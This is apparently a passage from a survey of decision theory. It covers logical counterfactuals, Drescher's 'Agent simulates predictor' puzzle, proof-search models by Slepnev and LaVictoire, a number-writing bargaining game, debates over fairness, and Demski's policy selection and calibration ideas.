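*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* suggests that an agent should forget things about itself until each of its options is consistent with what it still knows. Faced with the $5 and $10 notes, it forgets that it always picks the larger payoff and remembers only that it takes the $5 with some probability *p*. Its average payoff is 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0, so it takes the $10. No spurious proof can arise, because the agent has forgotten the premises that would show what it will do.

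On this view, the chicken rule lets an agent act as though it had forgotten something without forgetting it. The post doesn't give a general method for choosing what to forget, and the choice can change what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that forgets its own decision but remembers that the closed box is full will take both boxes.

Demski has explored a way to keep evidential reasoning and still cross the bridge. By the standard definition, the probability of an explosion given that the agent crosses is

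```
P(explosion and crossing) / P(crossing)
```

If conditional probability is defined as a ratio, an agent that is certain that crossing implies an explosion must assign probability 1 to an explosion given crossing, as long as it gives crossing any chance at all. Demski would drop this definition and treat the conditional probability as a basic belief, as some philosophers do. The agent could then accept the implication and still expect to get across. He claimed that such an agent could escape both the spurious proofs and the troll, but this leaves open which basic beliefs it should have.

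No account of logical counterfactuals had won general acceptance by 2026. Soares and Fallenstein surveyed the problem in 2015 and were unsure whether a satisfactory account existed. Kocurek discussed the challenge in the proceedings of the December 2024 Amsterdam Colloquium. The agent that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested in 2026 didn't need such an account because its designers had supplied the dependence.

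## Agents that can compute what their predictor did

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed "Agent simulates predictor", the puzzle that prompted the 2011 exchange. He said he had distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had already discussed. Drescher's agent loses the million because it can work out exactly what the predictor did, whereas the agent that two-boxes in world2() does so because it can't work out how the prediction relates to its own choice.

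### The problem step by step

The boxes and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, without simulating the agent in detail. The agent uses updateless decision theory and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full.

The weaker party can predict the stronger one. The commuter's employer may not understand half of what she does at work, but he can still be sure that she will take both envelopes if he leaves two on her desk and she can work out what is in them.

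The agent's reasoning goes like this:

1. It runs the predictor's program and learns the prediction.
2. The prediction now has a probability of 1, whichever action the agent supposes it will take.
3. The closed box therefore contains the same amount either way, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. This holds whether the box turned out to be full or empty.
4. The agent takes both boxes.

The predictor can go through these steps too, without knowing the details of the agent's simulation. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows the predictor leaving the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

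A program consisting of the single instruction "return 1" does far better. As an agent, it is a lookup table with one row. The predictor reads the instruction and fills the box, so the program collects $1,000,000.

One reader in 2011 thought the puzzle contradicted itself, because we find the prediction by assuming the predictor foresees the agent's choice, but find the choice by assuming the prediction stays the same whatever the agent does. Only the first assumption is part of the problem, since the agent makes the second in its own reasoning. Different agents do get different predictions, but an agent that has already computed its own prediction can no longer take this into account.

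The world program shows what the agent has lost:

```
def world():
    closed = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    opened = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return closed + opened
```

Before the agent runs predictor(), it can ask how that program's output is related to its own. Afterwards, it can replace the first line with "closed = 0", which leaves a table with two correct entries, $0 for one box and $1,000 for both. But by evaluating the predictor, the agent has replaced a program tied to its own decision with a constant, which is as independent of its action as the commuter's printed bonus.

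This is a version of Nesov's worry about who writes the table, except that here the agent writes it. The agent calculates correctly, and the number it gets depends on what sort of agent would do that calculation and then act on the result.

A causal decision theorist will see nothing wrong with the agent's choice, since she would take both boxes anyway. The puzzle is more awkward for supporters of updateless decision theory, because agents that follow it are supposed to get the million.

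### Two ways to divide the advantages

Slepnev modeled the puzzle as two proof searches. The agent searches all proofs up to a length *M* and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor searches proofs up to a much smaller length *N* for a proof of what the agent will do. To compensate for its shorter search, the predictor has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent.

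The predictor reasons that the agent has time to simulate it, so the agent will prove that the closed box contains some amount *X*. The agent will then prove that one-boxing pays *X* and two-boxing pays *X* + 1,000. If the agent took one box anyway, it must have found another proof that one-boxing pays more than *X* + 1,000. One-boxing would then provably have two different payoffs, and since the agent did take one box, its proof system would be inconsistent. The extra axiom rules out this inconsistency, so the predictor expects two-boxing.

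One reader called the predictor's extra axiom an unfair advantage. Giving the agent a matching axiom about the predictor would not fix this, because two systems that each have an axiom that the other is consistent would both be inconsistent.

Patrick LaVictoire later showed that the result depends on which advantage the agent has and which the predictor has. He used two proof systems, Peano arithmetic and the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC). ZFC is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. In both of his versions, the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it can't prove what the agent will do.

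| Agent | Predictor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | Peano arithmetic, no limit | One-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| Peano arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | Two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent can't carry out the predictor's unlimited search, but it can reason about that search. The agent will finish in a limited number of steps, so Peano arithmetic can prove what it does by tracing those steps. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic won't prove anything false about the agent. The agent can therefore give a short proof that the closed box is full if and only if it takes one box. It first looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000 and finds none. It then looks for a proof that some action pays $1,000,000, finds that one-boxing does, and takes one box.

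In the second version, the agent can compute the predictor's entire search. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and it takes them. If the box is empty, the highest payoff it can prove is $1,000, again for taking both. The predictor needs only a short proof to establish that the agent takes both boxes in either case.

Whether being smarter hurts an agent depends on how it is smarter. The agent with stronger axioms does well because it can trust the predictor without knowing the prediction. The agent with more computing time knows the prediction, and its axioms give it no reason to trust the predictor's reasoning.

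A commenter on LaVictoire's result thought one could defend two-boxing by arguing that if the agent doesn't know that the predictor's proof system is consistent, perhaps it shouldn't count on the prediction being right. The commenter still worried that the agent proves one-boxing pays nothing and can't prove that it pays a million. An agent that takes both boxes could in principle have proved both statements vacuously, or neither.

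### Writing down a number

Soares and Fallenstein describe a negotiation game in which the same weakness costs an agent money. A human and an agent that follows updateless decision theory each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely.

The human doesn't know in any detail how the agent works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. If the human writes 9, the agent will foresee this and can then get at most $1. So the human writes 9, the agent writes 1, and they receive $9 and $1 respectively.

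| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | anything | $10 if the agent writes 0, otherwise nothing | $0 |

Writing 10 would be a gamble, because the agent would get nothing no matter what it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0. Writing 9 would still let the agent gain a dollar by giving way.

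Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage, although both players write their numbers without seeing each other's. The agent in effect lets the human go first, because it treats the human's number as a constant before choosing its own. A crude program that always writes 5 would do better against a human who knew about it, because the human would have to write 5 too. A program that always writes 9 would do better still and leave the human with $1, but two programs that always write 9 would get nothing against each other.

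They credit the game to Slepnev. Wei Dai later wrote that the citation seemed wrong and that, as far as he knew, he had been the first to propose the game as a difficulty for updateless decision theory. He believed Drescher had condensed "Agent simulates predictor" from it to capture something about real bargaining.

### Whether the problem is fair

Drescher's predictor reasons about the agent's decision theory, which breaks the policy-only rule. One might reply that the violation is only technical, because the predictor still fills the box whenever it can tell that the agent will take one box.

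But two agents that make the same choice can get different payoffs. Suppose one program returns 1 immediately, and another returns 1 only after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. In LaVictoire's second version, the first program gets a million dollars and the other gets nothing, because the predictor leaves the box empty when it can't prove what the program will do.

Chris Leong raised this difficulty on LessWrong in 2018. He accepted that Newcomb's problem is fair, but argued that in Drescher's puzzle the agent's algorithm matters as well as its decision, because the predictor may mispredict agents whose algorithms are too complex for it.

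Wei Dai answered that a problem is fair if it captures something about a real problem, and that bargaining is a real problem. Leong thought this showed only that life is unfair. He pointed out that in some games, an agent that becomes too rational gives the other players a reason to get rid of it. Dai then asked what purpose the label "fair" served. The puzzle didn't look impossible to him, so he saw little point in defining a class of fair problems that excluded it.

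Leong suspected that an agent could do well on such puzzles only by doing badly on others. Dai replied that an agent could first work out which kind of problem it was facing and then use whichever decision theory suits that problem. This answers the general worry but not the hardest case, in which the agent works out so much about its problem that it has computed the prediction before it chooses a theory.

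By 2018 Slepnev agreed that the puzzle did not seem fair "in spirit". He had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problem for updateless decision theory: single-player games, programs that can use an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, and formulas in a logic of provability. None of these classes limits computing time, and Drescher's puzzle is about such limits. Slepnev had not managed to define a fair class for ordinary programs and considered that problem open.

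Another participant suggested making the puzzle fair by imagining a long series of games in which the predictor can look back at all the earlier ones. If an agent keeps taking one box, the predictor will learn to expect it, regardless of how the agent's code works, so only the policy matters over the long run. But this changes the problem, since Drescher's agent plays once and has no record.

*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, a LessWrong post from 2018, argues that real predictors would raise the same difficulty. A real predictor would understand some agents much better than others, whereas examples like Newcomb's problem, for convenience, give it a single accuracy, such as 90%, for every agent. Being easy to predict could then benefit an agent more than choosing well, as in the post's hypothetical case of agents that would eliminate anyone they couldn't predict.

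### Choosing a policy early

Another reader of Slepnev's post argued in 2011 that if the agent's choice is settled by the time it runs the simulation, the important choice happened earlier, and we should ask about that one instead. Abram Demski built a method on much the same idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017).

Demski's agent uses a logical inductor, the algorithm from the discussion of Troll Bridge that gradually learns which mathematical statements are true. The inductor's beliefs improve as it runs. The agent first runs it for a short time and uses those early beliefs to choose a policy, which specifies how to turn later beliefs into an action. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the resulting beliefs.

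Suppose the agent calculates for one second before choosing its policy, the predictor has a minute to calculate, and the agent then has an hour before it must act. After one second, the agent doesn't know what the predictor will do, but it knows the predictor has time to work out which policy it chose. The policy "take one box, whatever I find out later" therefore looks like it has the highest payoff, so the agent adopts it. The predictor repeats the one-second calculation, finds the policy and fills the box. During its hour, the agent can compute that the box is full, but under its policy it still leaves the extra $1,000.

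The best policy depends on how the predictor responds to uncertainty. If the predictor fills the box whenever the chance of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can take both boxes 5% of the time and average $1,000,050. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to the chance of one-boxing, one-boxing 95% of the time averages only $950,050, and the agent does best by always taking one box.

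The method also handles a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega replaces the coin toss with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. An agent that chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit agrees to pay, just as it would before a coin toss.

Demski gives another example, which has the same structure as Drescher's puzzle but puts the agent's existence at stake instead of the million dollars. Someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it arbitrary goals, and runs it only after checking its code to make sure it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If it reasons from the fact that it exists, it has no reason to plant them, but if it chooses its policy before working out whether it exists, it plants them.

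### How early is early enough

The agent has to choose after it has learned enough to choose sensibly but before it computes the prediction, because once it knows the prediction it will take both boxes. If it chooses too soon, it may have almost no idea how predictors behave or which policies lead to money. Demski calls his method a "dirty trick" because it gives no rule for finding the right moment.

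Suppose Omega uses the question of whether 7 × 8 is even in place of a coin toss. To treat the answer as random, the agent would have to choose its policy before it could multiply small numbers, and such an agent isn't fit to choose anything. Demski accepts this as a real trade-off. An agent that treats easier calculations as open questions has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

The more an agent's policy relies on later discoveries, the harder the policy is for a weak predictor to predict. Suppose an agent tries to avoid a bad early choice by adding an exception, such as "take one box, unless I later discover that the predictor ignores me". If the predictor turned out to be tossing a coin, the exception would save the agent $1,000. But a predictor that does try to predict the agent has to foresee whether the exception will apply. If the agent needs an hour to find that out, a predictor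 with only a minute may be unable to tell what the agent will do, and may leave the box empty.

One reader asked why the agent should use only two stages, since it could use even earlier beliefs to decide how to use its early beliefs, and so on. The same reader warned that an agent may hand control to beings that don't exist if it ignores too much of what it knows, because they are still possible under its early beliefs, but may miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

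Policy selection doesn't solve Troll Bridge either. The agent's early calculation eventually becomes long enough to find the argument against crossing, however slowly it grows from one problem to the next.

In the number game, if an agent settles on 9 before it knows anything about its opponent, an opponent that can foresee this will write 1. But the opponent may have settled on 9 as well, and then neither gets anything. Each player gains by committing before the other has finished thinking, but committing earlier means knowing less. In 2017 Demski expected games between such agents to change dramatically if they chose their policies at different stages. In later work he counted this among the main problems with updateless decision theory, which he described as "going in blind". He suspected solving it would require significant departures from the theory.

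Demski also drew the more general conclusion from his method that a decision problem looks like a function to someone outside it, who can put in different agents and see what each one gets. To an agent inside, "things are just the way they are". The agent can recover something like this function by going back to an earlier stage of its own calculation, before the relevant facts were settled. But each stage gives a different function, and nothing marks one of them as correct. In Drescher's puzzle, the agent calculates after one second that it would get $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. After an hour, if it has no policy to hold it back, it calculates $0 for one box and $1,000 for both.

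### Policies and single acts

An agent that has computed what is in a closed box is in much the same position as one that can see inside it. One participant in the earlier discussions suggested restating Drescher's puzzle to resemble Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The question is then whether an agent that sees an empty box should still leave the $1,000, given that agents that would do so usually find the box full.

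MacAskill tried to reconcile competing decision theories by using one to evaluate acts and another to evaluate policies or characters. Demski argued against this in a 2026 essay that contrasts two views of what a decision theory is for. On the first view, it is used to advise someone who already has certain beliefs and options. On the second, a designer uses it to compare decision procedures, each of which turns beliefs and options into an action. The designer needs a full account of the problem, which Demski defines as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns an outcome and its value, possibly with some randomness. The function may query the procedure for its action in several situations, but it can't read the procedure's source code.

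This makes his earlier remarks about a problem's "construction" more precise and brings his view close to that of the commenter who rejected Drescher's puzzle in 2011. The definition covers a predictor that considers what the agent would do on finding the box empty, but not one that reasons from the agent's source code.

A full account of the problem also lets us check whether an agent's beliefs match what happens to agents like it. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for an agent if they do. The gum problem can fail this test. If causal decision theorists always chew, then the statistics linking chewing to the gene cannot describe them, and one who knew this would have no reason to believe the statistics applied to her. Demski thinks it is unfair to blame a theory for a bad result when the problem gives the agent following that theory false beliefs.

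People could disagree about how strict the test should be, and the two versions Demski considers favour different theories. The looser version allows a predictor to imagine the agent seeing an empty box that never actually appears. Updateless decision theory, which leaves the $1,000, is optimal when judged by average results on problems of this kind. The stricter version requires an imagined agent to know that it might be imaginary. Causal and evidential theorists fare better under this version because their agents then have what they need to choose well using everything they know. Demski prefers the looser version because it seems to cover more problems, but he accepts that the two may be equally general.

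One reader had the opposite intuition about which problems make sense. This reader found the gum problem fairly clear, since a person with the gene can still resist the urge to chew. The reader thought an agent has no such freedom in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, because an agent that sees the contents cannot take the action that contradicts the prediction.

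Demski's other argument is about what makes something a single agent. The parts of an animal, such as its heart and lungs, mostly work together, and he thinks good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against one another. An agent's decisions conflict if it would pay to bind its later self. But he doesn't conclude that every agent must be updateless. An agent that cares only about the world where the coin actually landed heads can refuse to pay Omega without internal conflict, because how the coin landed partly determines its goals. He says this part of the theory is unfinished.

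Defenders of single acts can also object that updateless decision theory needs a prior, the beliefs the agent would have before it observed anything, and that someone has to decide which mathematical truths the prior should include. Demski himself calls this a real drawback. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's present beliefs (and, for the causal version, its beliefs about causes). In Drescher's puzzle, the output of predictor() is a mathematical truth, and if the prior includes it, even the best policy takes both boxes.

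Calibration is also a strong requirement for a real agent, which may be badly wrong about its circumstances. Demski would give up calibration only for guarantees about what an agent eventually learns. Vanessa Kosoy had already argued that decision theory should start with learning. In her view, decision theorists go wrong by assuming that the agent has a model of the world and asking only how it should choose, because a model means little without an account of how the agent could have learned it. An agent that had played against Drescher's predictor many times could at least notice that the box was empty whenever it computed the contents first.
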